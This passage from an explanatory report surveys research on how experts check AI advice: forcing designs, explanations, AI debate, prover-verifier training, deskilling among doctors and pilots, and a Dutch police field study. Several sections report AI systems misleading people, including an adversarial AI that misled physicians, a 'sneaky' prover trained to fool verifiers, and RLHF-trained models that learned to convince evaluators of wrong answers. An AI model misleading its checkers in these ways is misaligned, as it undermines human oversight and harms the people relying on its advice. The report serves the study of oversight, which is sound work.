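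Researchers have also mostly tested forcing on single answers, not on long conversations like those in which an adversarial AI misled physicians. Warning people beforehand takes less effort than any of these designs. Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in a medical setting, which found that warnings can reduce how much of an AI's bias people adopt. The first experiment described the same error rate either as the AI's accuracy or as its risk of error, and stressing the risk of error worked better. Suppliers will probably prefer to state the accuracy, as in "95% accurate" rather than "wrong one time in 20".

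### Showing the evidence without a recommendation

A more radical remedy is to withhold the AI's conclusion. The system helps the analyst explore the evidence for and against each possibility, and the analyst decides. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared this design with ordinary recommendations. In the study, 290 members of the public judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. A simulated AI was right 70% of the time.

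Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but their errors did. Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how much evidence they demand before saying yes. If *H* is the share of real themes a person detects, *F* is the share of false themes they accept, and *Z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

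sensitivity = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

threshold = −½ × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

Recommendations lowered the threshold by 0.19 compared with no AI, or by 0.34 when they came with explanations. Suppose an analyst recognises 70% of real foreign influence campaigns and wrongly flags 10% of innocent groups. If the threshold fell by 0.34 and sensitivity stayed the same, the analyst would recognise 81% of real campaigns but flag 17% of innocent groups. If half of the cases were real, overall accuracy would rise only from 80% to 82%. A minister who cared most about avoiding false accusations would be much worse served, but a performance review based on accuracy would not show this.

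People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had a threshold close to that of people with no AI. The difference of 0.09 was not significant, but the data are also compatible with a shift as large as the one that recommendations caused. People who explored the evidence averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who received only a recommendation. Benk and Miller also found that people with more task knowledge were better at telling real themes from false ones but lowered their thresholds just as much. They were skilled puzzle solvers, though, and trained analysts might behave differently.

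Withholding the AI's conclusion does little harm when the AI and the analyst are about equally good, as they were here. With superhuman output, it could mean losing the most valuable part. Withholding the conclusion would probably suit questions with several defensible answers, such as the cooperative's choice of method in Anthropic's trial.

### When explanations help

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested AI advice with and without explanations on three sets of tasks, using an AI about as accurate as the participants. The advice improved performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Many people had expected explanations to help experts notice bad reasoning, but they made participants more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct.

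Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that the explanations in earlier studies took about as much effort to check as doing the task itself. They ran five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which exit a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some versions it also highlighted its path through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

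The highlighted path reduced the number of wrong suggestions that people accepted in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Checking whether a coloured line hits a wall is much quicker than solving a maze that large. Written directions for the same path ("left, up, right") did not help, because readers had to trace every step themselves. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the researchers paid them more for correct answers.

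Both sets of results follow from a simple comparison of costs and benefits. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is wrong, *d* the share of its errors that a check would catch and correct, *L* the loss to the checker from an uncaught error, and *C* the cost of checking. A check is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

An explanation helps to the extent that it makes checking easier or more likely to find an error. An explanation that does neither may still make the AI look competent. The reader then underestimates *p* and checks less, which would produce the pattern Bansal and colleagues found.

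The comparison also shows why good AI systems are hard to supervise. Suppose an error costs £1,000, a check catches half of the errors, and an analyst's time is worth £1 a minute. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, a check is worth doing if it takes less than 100 minutes, but if the AI is wrong 2% of the time, that limit falls to ten minutes. The analyst would then sensibly accept the answer unchecked, even if an explanation shortened the check from an hour to half an hour. For people to keep checking as AI improves, the time a check takes has to fall about as fast as the error rate.

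An intermediary has even less incentive to check, because *L* is the loss to the person doing the checking. If the minister suffers most of the harm from a false accusation, an analyst may reasonably check less than the minister would want. Making analysts answerable for errors they could have caught raises their *L*, much as the larger payments did in the maze experiment.

Few explanations in medicine or intelligence contain errors as easy to see as a path through a wall. In the dermatology experiment, citations about the right disease made wrong answers look supported. Bokov and colleagues cite a study in which explanations increased physicians' agreement with a model's diagnoses even though a fair number of the explanations contained errors. They also cite evidence that a model's written reasoning can justify an answer after the fact without mentioning what led to it. An analyst who checked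 such an explanation could learn whether the argument is sound, but not whether the system would use it again on the next case.

Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* reports that explanations and confidence scores had no significant average effect in a meta-analysis of more than 300 results by Vaccaro and colleagues. If most of the explanations did not make checking much easier, the average could be near zero even if the few that did had large benefits.

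Some researchers leave explanations unfinished so that the reader has to do part of the work. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, one with 264 people finding the shortest route through a network and one with 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions. But *AI Watchdog* cites a result in which a partial solution protected people better than no explanation but less than the complete solution. The findings may differ because leaving something out makes people think but also makes the answer harder to check.

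### Opposed arguments

An expert can also use a second AI, rewarded for finding fault with the first, to help check its advice. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two systems argue for different answers before a judge who knows less than either. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. If one debater makes a long argument with a single bad step, the other can point it out, and the judge has to examine only that step.

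Khan and colleagues tested debate between AI models in their 2024 paper *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges chose between two answers to a question about a story they had not read, while the debaters could read and quote it. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. They were right about 78% of the time with a single AI adviser, which the researchers told to argue for the wrong answer half of the time.

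*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, published by Kenton and colleagues in the same year, covered more kinds of question but used weaker language models as judges. Debate again did better than a single adviser with a randomly assigned side. Its advantage over letting the judge answer alone was clearest when the debaters had a text the judge could not see. The results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where the judge had the same information but less ability. This limitation matters because an analyst facing a superhuman system may have all the documents and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

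In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues went back to human judges and asked them to assess claims about Covid-19, on which they already had opinions. Judgements were about ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. People with mainstream views about the pandemic gained considerably more than sceptics. Officials also have opinions before they read a brief, so the smaller gain among people who began with mistaken beliefs is probably more relevant to them.

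The single adviser in these experiments is easy to outperform because it is designed to be wrong half of the time. An official whose AI adviser was right on 95% of similar questions would do better, on average, by accepting its answers than by judging debates with 88% accuracy. Debate is more attractive when nobody knows how reliable the adviser is or when the supplier might have tuned it. It could also be useful when there is no right answer. If one agent had argued for weighting farms by production and another for counting them equally, the analysts in Anthropic's trial would almost certainly have noticed that they were making a choice.

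The side-by-side table in the trial by Everett and colleagues is a milder version of the same idea, because it shows an expert where two opinions conflict and what is wrong with each. But the same AI wrote both its own diagnosis and the criticism of the physician's, so it had no rival with a reason to expose its mistakes. The AI also left out the table in 10% of the cases where the physician answered first.

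### Answers that a weaker checker can follow

Developers can train the system itself to produce work that is easier to check, instead of adding a critic as debate does. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They had found that training a model only to get the right answer can make its written solutions harder for people to check.

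Their method trains two models against each other. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A stronger model, the prover, plays one of two roles. In the helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solution, and the process repeats. The prover can't rely on a style that merely sounds convincing, because the verifier has trained on wrong solutions written in that style.

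The researchers also gave the solutions to people who had little time to check them. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, although the only checker used in training was the small model. This is encouraging for intermediaries because it suggests that a supplier could use a small automated checker to make output easier for human experts to follow. However, the model that had to be easy to check solved fewer problems than one trained only for correct answers. The training also made the sneaky prover better at deceiving people, who became worse at spotting its mistakes.

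Training on human approval alone can do more harm than good. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues rewarded models for answers that human evaluators rated as correct. The models became better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on reading questions and 18% on programming tasks. A supplier that improved its product by asking analysts which reports they found most convincing might unintentionally get the same result.

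Breaking an answer into separate claims may make it checkable with less effort. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) studied language models that inspect computer code using notes from an automated analysis tool, some of which were false. No people took part, but the models were in much the same position as an analyst who receives a classifier's output. A false assurance that the code contained a safety check lowered the models' detection of real weaknesses by up to 19 points. A false warning that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, often because the model looked for the check and found it.

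Telling the model to treat the notes with suspicion did not reliably help, and the best such instruction failed when Liu and Gao tried it on new examples. Verifying each claim in a separate step and then showing the model which claims had failed worked better. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when it was given false assurances, but the gain for another model was half as large and not significant. Human analysts might also benefit from checking reassurances separately, since reassurances give them no reason to look further.

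People seem to benefit from this kind of structure too. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which dividing a data analysis into editable steps and assumptions made it easier for users to verify and steer the AI's work. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the structure to a whole treatment plan. Its system lists the possible treatments, what must be true before each can go ahead, which unknown facts could change the choice, and what to do if the first option fails. In one case, the system ranked cautious radiotherapy first for a frail patient with a suspected recurrence, but made it conditional on tests that had not yet been done.

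Wang and colleagues had 250 physicians write treatment strategies for 40 difficult cases and scored them against requirements set by senior specialists.

| Support | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 53.4 |
| Search of the system's knowledge base | 61.1 |
| The system's structured strategy | 66.3 |

More than half of the improvement came with access to the knowledge base alone. The system's own strategies scored 19 points higher than those of the physicians who used it, so the physicians left out much of what it offered. The score measures how many of the specialists' requirements a strategy included, so a physician could have raised it by copying the system's strategy. It does not measure whether physicians noticed the system's mistakes. The layout may well make errors easier to find, but testing this would require an experiment in which the system's advice contains errors.

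### Teaching the expert what the system knows

All of these remedies change the advice or the way people receive it. Another possibility is to teach the system's knowledge to the expert who checks its advice. If this can be done, some of the system's superhuman output will no longer be beyond that expert's ability.

Schut and colleagues tried this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (*PNAS*, 2025). AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. The researchers searched its network for patterns of activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They treated each pattern as a possible concept and kept only those that a weaker network could learn from examples and that human games did not already explain well.

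Four leading grandmasters tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better the second time.

If each grandmaster had been as likely to get worse as to improve, all four would have improved by chance one time in 16. The study also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles. It is good evidence that people at the top of a field can learn something from a superhuman system, but it provides little evidence about how much they can learn or how many experts could do it.

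Chess also made the task easier than most. A strong program can play out a disputed position and show who wins, so the grandmasters had good reason to believe AlphaZero's solutions even when they looked strange. An analyst who learned a system's concepts for forecasting foreign governments would have to wait years to learn whether they were sound. Learning them could even make the analyst worse at checking the system, because someone who reasons with its concepts may also miss whatever they leave out. Schut and colleagues tested whether the grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves and did not test whether they could catch its mistakes.

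### Passing the advice on

None of these experiments included a third person who had to make a decision based on the expert's conclusion. Everett and colleagues' physicians gave the final diagnosis themselves, and the participants in the forcing and maze experiments made their own final decisions. The judges in debates were the closest to officials, since they knew less than their advisers and had to choose between them, but no human stood between them and the AI systems. The people who checked Kirchner and colleagues' solutions only had to say whether each one was correct.

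Some of these remedies would probably reach the official better than others. A 30-second wait may make the analyst think, but it doesn't show in the brief. If the analyst includes them, the official can see an answer the analyst recorded before consulting the AI, a list of claims with the result of each check, or the best argument on the other side. The official could also check a highlighted path through a maze without trusting anyone, by following it to see whether it hits a wall.

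Researchers could test this with existing methods. They could plant errors in an AI's advice, give the advice to analysts, and randomly assign officials to receive either the analyst's conclusion alone or the conclusion with the analyst's first answer and the points on which the AI disagreed. They would then measure how often officials avoided acting on the planted errors and how often the extra material led them to reject correct advice.

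## What happens to experts' own skill after AI arrives

An intermediary usually catches an AI system's error by knowing or working out something the system got wrong, as the physicians in the dermatology experiment did. The correction rate *r* therefore depends partly on how skilled the expert is without the system. An expert who uses it every day may lose some of that skill, and a newcomer may never develop it.

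*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that deskilling is fairly easy to notice, because people's scores drop, and easy in principle to reverse, because they can start practising again. Someone who trained with AI from the beginning has no earlier scores for comparison, so an organisation might employ such people for years before discovering that they cannot work without it. Research on both problems covers only the AI system and the expert, and leaves out the official whom the expert advises.

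### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for and removes adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The centres then switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before AI arrived with 648 from the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre,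 when doctors were still getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it, but did not measure any of these.

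The fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the study had no control group of centres that never introduced AI. The date determined which later colonoscopies used AI, but the comparison between the earlier and later periods was not randomised. The fall also varied greatly between centres. The "after" figures below are derived from the published totals.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, with it switched off | Change in points |
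|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That would explain why rates fell more at some centres than others, but not why they fell at all four, since regression to the mean should also have raised the rates at the low centres. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 male doctors fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%. This difference is hard to explain as a general effect of working with AI.

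The mix of patients also changed. A larger share of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, but they were also slightly younger as a group, and younger people have fewer. The researchers could adjust for sex and age, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred.

Workload is perhaps the most serious rival explanation. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Doctors inspect the bowel while withdrawing the instrument, and the time they spent on this would have helped to test the explanation, but the researchers had no record of it.

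Colonoscopies with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients in the second period. This was also below the earlier unaided rate, although the difference could be due to chance. Busier clinics or lower-risk patients would reduce detection both with and without AI. A loss of skill might do the same, since the doctor still has to steer the camera and look. If skill loss was the cause, randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI. AI appeared to raise detection at these centres by about three points, but only compared with doctors who were already finding fewer adenomas than before.

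*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published criticisms, including that the study's other measures did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main measure, and the drop narrowly missed significance (p = 0.071). Advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but they were so rare that the study could have missed a large change.

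### Attempts to find the effect again

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

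| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group got significantly worse after losing the AI. The inexperienced doctors kept almost none of their gain once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors. The unadjusted figures show a larger lasting gain, mostly because the doctors who found the most polyps did a larger share of the later colonoscopies.

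The Norwegian result does not refute the Polish one. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. These doctors also detected no more with AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention, in which case it was unlikely to erode their skill. A loss confined to growths smaller than 5 millimetres would not have appeared in the figures. Among the inexperienced doctors, more than a year of extra practice could have hidden some harm.

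The studies also differed in that the Polish doctors still used AI on some days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would be better news for a doctor who moves to a hospital without AI than for an intermediary who uses it every week and has to notice its mistakes.

A three-year observational study by the endoscopists Okumura, Kudo and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection after AI arrived, and doctors who already had high detection rates improved faster. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this a reassuring signal, though doctors may improve over three years for many reasons besides AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians and found only the Polish study. This evidence justifies measuring experts' unaided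 skill but is too limited to predict how much of it they will lose.

### Good results with the AI switched on

The strongest evidence that AI helps a medical service comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports final results for almost 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system decided whether a mammogram needed one reader or two and helped the readers find suspicious areas.

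The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that are found before the next round or within two years of the last one. With AI, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, but it ruled out an increase of 20% or more, the limit the researchers had set. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and AI did not increase false alarms.

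These results are good for patients, but they don't measure how well the radiologists would now read mammograms alone. Suppose a radiologist finds 74% of cancers unaided, an AI system finds 70%, and their misses are independent. Together they find 92%. If the radiologist's unaided rate then falls to 60%, the pair still finds 88%, so a hospital that counted only detected cancers would see a large improvement over the 74% found before AI arrived. But the human check would be weaker, because the radiologist would now catch 60% of the cancers the AI missed instead of 74%.

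MASAI's control group cannot fill this gap, because the trial compared it with the AI group, not with the same radiologists' earlier work. The trial does show how quickly radiologists can lose practice, since AI reduced their screen-reading workload by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

### Pilots and the autopilot

Aviation has a much longer record. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months, and then tested them. The pilots could still scan instruments and handle the controls, but had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations. American rules reflect this difference. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone by sight, but loses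 the right to fly by instruments after six months.

Airline pilots fly constantly, but automation does much of the flying. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports a simulator study of 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. When the researchers took away different parts of the automation, most pilots still controlled the aircraft well, even those who rarely practised.

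The pilots had more trouble when they had to navigate without the flight computer or notice a failed instrument without a warning. In the navigation test, they strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude on five of 32 occasions, and those deviations averaged almost 4,700 feet. All 16 pilots had learned the older method of navigation in training, but none still practised it. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of the aircraft this way is "flat-out intellectual work".

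Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on these mental tasks. The pilots reported thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with full automation, compared with 7% when they flew without the autopilot or the system that shows them how to steer. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots might keep their mental skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. The study had not tested the same pilots earlier, so it shows which skills were weak but not how much skill the pilots had lost.

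An intermediary's work is more like spotting a failed instrument than steering. If the pattern carries over, an analyst might still handle routine tasks such as running a query or formatting a brief, but lose the ability to see when a result makes no sense.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has responded mainly with advice. It issued a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, in 2013. *Maintaining Manual Skills* (Werfelman, 2017) reported another alert in 2017, which asked airlines to encourage pilots to fly manually. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) covers both monitoring automation and flying by hand. These documents recommend practice but don't require a set amount. The two alerts concentrated on manual flying, though Casner's pilots had kept most of their physical flying skill and had more trouble with the thinking involved.

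### Learning with AI from the start

Trials of learning with AI have produced both large losses and clear gains. In a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues, about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students with unrestricted access did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in a later exam taken without GPT-4. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely removed the harm.

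Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and let about half use AI. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards. They were still 3.9 points ahead a week later, though that difference was not quite significant (p = 0.068). Across 14 other studies, they calculated an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. Many of those studies used systems designed for teaching, which an analyst at work is unlikely to have.

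How people use the AI seems to explain part of the disagreement. Most of Contractor and Reyes's students asked it to explain things, and they stayed ahead on the later test. Those who had it write for them submitted much better essays at first, but the advantage had vanished a week later. This comparison is weak because only about seven students used AI purely to write for them, and they chose to do so. Six experiments provide better evidence because they randomly steered learners towards working with the AI instead of delegating to it. In four of them, this improved later test scores.

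Experience may also affect whether using AI improves people's own skill. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial by Autor and colleagues in which a drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Senior lawyers may learn more because they can tell why a draft is good. But beginners can benefit too. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* describes research by Daniel Schwarcz in which law students who used AI to summarise legal materials were later better at applying the rules without it.

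Few of these experiments tested whether people could find mistakes. Shen and Tamkin (2026) came closest, in a study of 52 software engineers learning an unfamiliar programming library. According to *Brainrot* (2026), those who used AI were later worse at reading code and finding bugs, especially if they had used it passively. People need both skills to check a program written by AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews the research and concludes that none of it replaces a delayed test of verification, in which people would look for errors unaided some time after using AI.

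Until someone runs such a test, employers may judge new analysts by their work with AI, and that can mislead them. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people performed better with AI than they did after it was removed. Those who had asked the AI for help went on to solve 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, though the people who asked may have been weaker to begin with.

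### Who will become an expert

An organisation also needs people who want to spend years learning to do work that AI may do better. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), Anna Brandenberger, Hanna Mularczyk and Dora Woodruff surveyed graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics and received 268 replies from almost 60 institutions. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that about 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics, and more than three quarters said the speed of AI progress was reducing their motivation. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3% expected more difficulty finding an academic post.

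The survey probably overstates how many people will leave. It spread beyond the one department it was written for, so worried people may have been more likely to answer, and those who said they were less likely to stay may still stay. On the other hand, people answered before the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, so the results don't include any effect it had on their plans. Some of those who leave may become intermediaries elsewhere, since a government that needs someone to explain an AI's mathematics could hire a former academic.

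Employment data suggest the same outside mathematics. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) summarises payroll research by Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors, who found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fields most exposed to AI fell by about 16% relative to its trend after ChatGPT appeared, while older workers were unaffected. Officials would not notice a shortage until today's senior analysts, who learned their trade before AI arrived, retired. If training a replacement takes ten years, hiring more graduates at that point would not fix the shortage for another decade.

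### Practice, rotation and tests

Scheduled practice without AI is the most obvious remedy. Doctors at the Polish centres had something close to it, since they did almost half of their later colonoscopies with the system switched off. If the fall in detection was a loss of skill, this regular unaided work did not prevent it. In Casner's study, pilots who had recently practised flying manually did not clearly do better in the simulator, though 16 pilots are too few to rule out a benefit. Unaided work may help more if someone tells the experts what they missed, but neither study tested this.

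Rotation would move experts into jobs without AI for months at a time. The Norwegian trial is the closest test of this. Its doctors spent a long period without AI after using it and showed no clear loss of skill. But no comparison group continued to use AI, so the trial cannot show that the break restored anything. Rotation also has the drawback noted earlier, that experts need time to learn where a particular system fails.

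Skill tests can detect a loss of skill but do not reverse it, and one person's routine work rarely provides enough cases for a reliable test. A hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies from each period to have an 80% chance of noticing that a single doctor's detection rate had fallen from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Polish doctors averaged 42 each in the first period. Testing people on recorded cases with known answers would be faster, and a test for intermediaries should include wrong AI outputs. In mathematics, *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) proposes relying more on talks and oral examinations, where candidates have to show their understanding in person.

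Researchers have better evidence for changing how people use AI while they learn, as the trials of hints and guided use show. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that prompts people to think about how much they are handing over to the AI. On a later unaided test, those who received it did about as well as people who had never had AI, but no better, so the feedback seems to have prevented harm.

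### Skills that nobody needs any more

Some lost skills may not be worth saving. Few people can find a square root by hand, and nobody proposes that they practise it regularly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points out that people are often more capable with AI than they were before it, even if they would now do worse alone. On this view, a hospital should care about how many cancers it finds, and how well a doctor does without AI matters only if the system breaks down.

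*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) accepts that losing routine skills looks harmless if AI is always available and reliable, but argues that this reasoning fails where AI is weakest or absent. Intermediaries deal largely with the cases where AI is weakest, so losing these skills is more worrying for them than for an organisation's other staff.

An expert who checks an AI system's work can do without some skills. One who receives a machine-checkable certificate does not need to be able to find the proof. A doctor rejecting a false alarm needs to recognise healthy tissue in the place the system has marked, which may be possible without being good at searching. But when the system marks nothing, the doctor can find a missed growth only by searching for it, which is the skill the Polish study measured. An intelligence analyst is in the same position when a classifier fails to flag a foreign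 campaign. Among the skills that AI makes seem unnecessary, unaided search is therefore one of the riskiest for an intermediary to lose.

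## Field studies of people who translate algorithms for managers

*Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021) examines a small group of police staff in the Netherlands who turned an algorithm's crime predictions into advice for the managers who deploy patrols. By joining them at work, Waardenburg could observe the AI system, the intermediaries and the officials they advised. Her 31 months of fieldwork centred on one station in a large city and included 565 hours of observation and 33 interviews with data scientists, intermediaries, managers and patrol officers. She published the study with Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva in 2022 as *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*.

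### The map and its readers

The police's own data scientists built the Crime Anticipation System, or CAS, to predict where and when burglary, car theft and other common crimes would happen. It divides the country into squares 125 metres wide and the week into four-hour blocks. For every square, the data scientists assembled three years of records at two-week intervals. They then used logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how 47 predictors related to whether a crime followed. Nineteen describe the local population and housing, such as the average house price, and 28 describe past crime, such as the time since the last burglary. The squares with the highest probabilities appear in colour on a map.

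*Hotspots and blind spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018) describes a police force that gave a back-office group the job of interpreting maps of a model's predictions, because the lead data scientist doubted that police officers would study the maps themselves. The group had previously worked as "information officers", who looked up suspects and crime numbers on request and handed over the file without comment. One recalled that the department had served as a shelter for officers with back problems or illnesses. In 2013 they became "intelligence officers" with a longer job description. The data scientists worked in another building and met the intelligence officers about twice a year. They assumed that the officers could explain the predictions without knowing how the model produced them.

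### From messengers to curators

Waardenburg divides what followed into three roles, which she calls messenger, interpreter and curator. As messengers, the intelligence officers copied everything because they were afraid of leaving out a prediction that might come true. A week has 42 four-hour blocks and CAS covered four types of crime, so someone had to select a time from a menu 168 times and type whatever appeared into a Word document. The managers found the lists too long and tended to ignore them. One intelligence officer assumed that the managers probably knew what was behind the predictions, while a manager later said he expected that the people who knew CAS had thought its recommendations through.

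As interpreters, the intelligence officers tried to find out why a square turned red, because the reason affected what the police should do. For example, one officer, whom Waardenburg calls Fred, said that if a prediction came from many past crimes in an area, officers could patrol there, but if it came from signs of wealth, they should warn residents to improve their locks. The data scientists listed the variables but did not say which ones had mattered for a particular square. They said the model did not easily display this and its reasoning probably went beyond human reasoning.

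The intelligence officers then searched the police files for explanations and found what looked like a flaw. CAS often predicted burglaries in the morning. When people come home to a break-in, the report gives the whole period they were away, say 08:00 to 18:00, but CAS seemed to count only the start. The data scientists replied that theirs was the only scientifically proven method. When an intelligence officer pointed out that CAS was predicting car burglaries in a place closed to cars, the lead data scientist insisted that it was a parking area.

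The intelligence officers had more success with the managers, who wanted short lists and concrete details. They cut the predicted times from an average of 28 to five, and the locations from 56 to two. They added possible suspects and notes about the housing, without knowing whether these were related to the prediction. They also deleted predictions that made no sense to them, including burglary predictions when there had been no burglaries the week before. That rule in effect replaced three years of data with one week's, and it probably removed many of the warnings that the police could not have guessed.

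The managers liked the new briefings. Burglaries in the station's area fell by 47% in a year, which won the station a national award, and the managers gave CAS much of the credit. Waardenburg notes that criminals may have moved on to other crimes. Even if police work did cause the fall, the briefings by then combined CAS's output with its interpreters' work, so the figure is weak evidence of how good either was.

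As curators, the intelligence officers largely replaced the predictions with their own judgement. They asked the local IT desk for an Excel-based tool that sorted past police reports and averaged the time windows of past crimes. The tool made no predictions, but they could see how it worked. They picked out a problem themselves and sometimes checked afterwards whether CAS's predictions matched. They put their recommendation on a single slide and gave no source. The managers did not know about the change. The head of the intelligence department thought this was best, because he believed the managers needed a clear recommendation and not an account of the tools behind it.

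By this time the intelligence officers, who had once waited for requests, had about 20 minutes at the start of management meetings to tell their superiors where to send patrols. The managers usually followed their advice. The intelligence officers also displaced the neighbourhood officers, who had previously written the to-do lists for their own areas.

The account of the earliest stage probably relies partly on memory, since CAS arrived in 2015 and the fieldwork began in October 2016. The later stages are better documented because Waardenburg attended 47 management meetings and 123 briefings.

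### Advice in the algorithm's name

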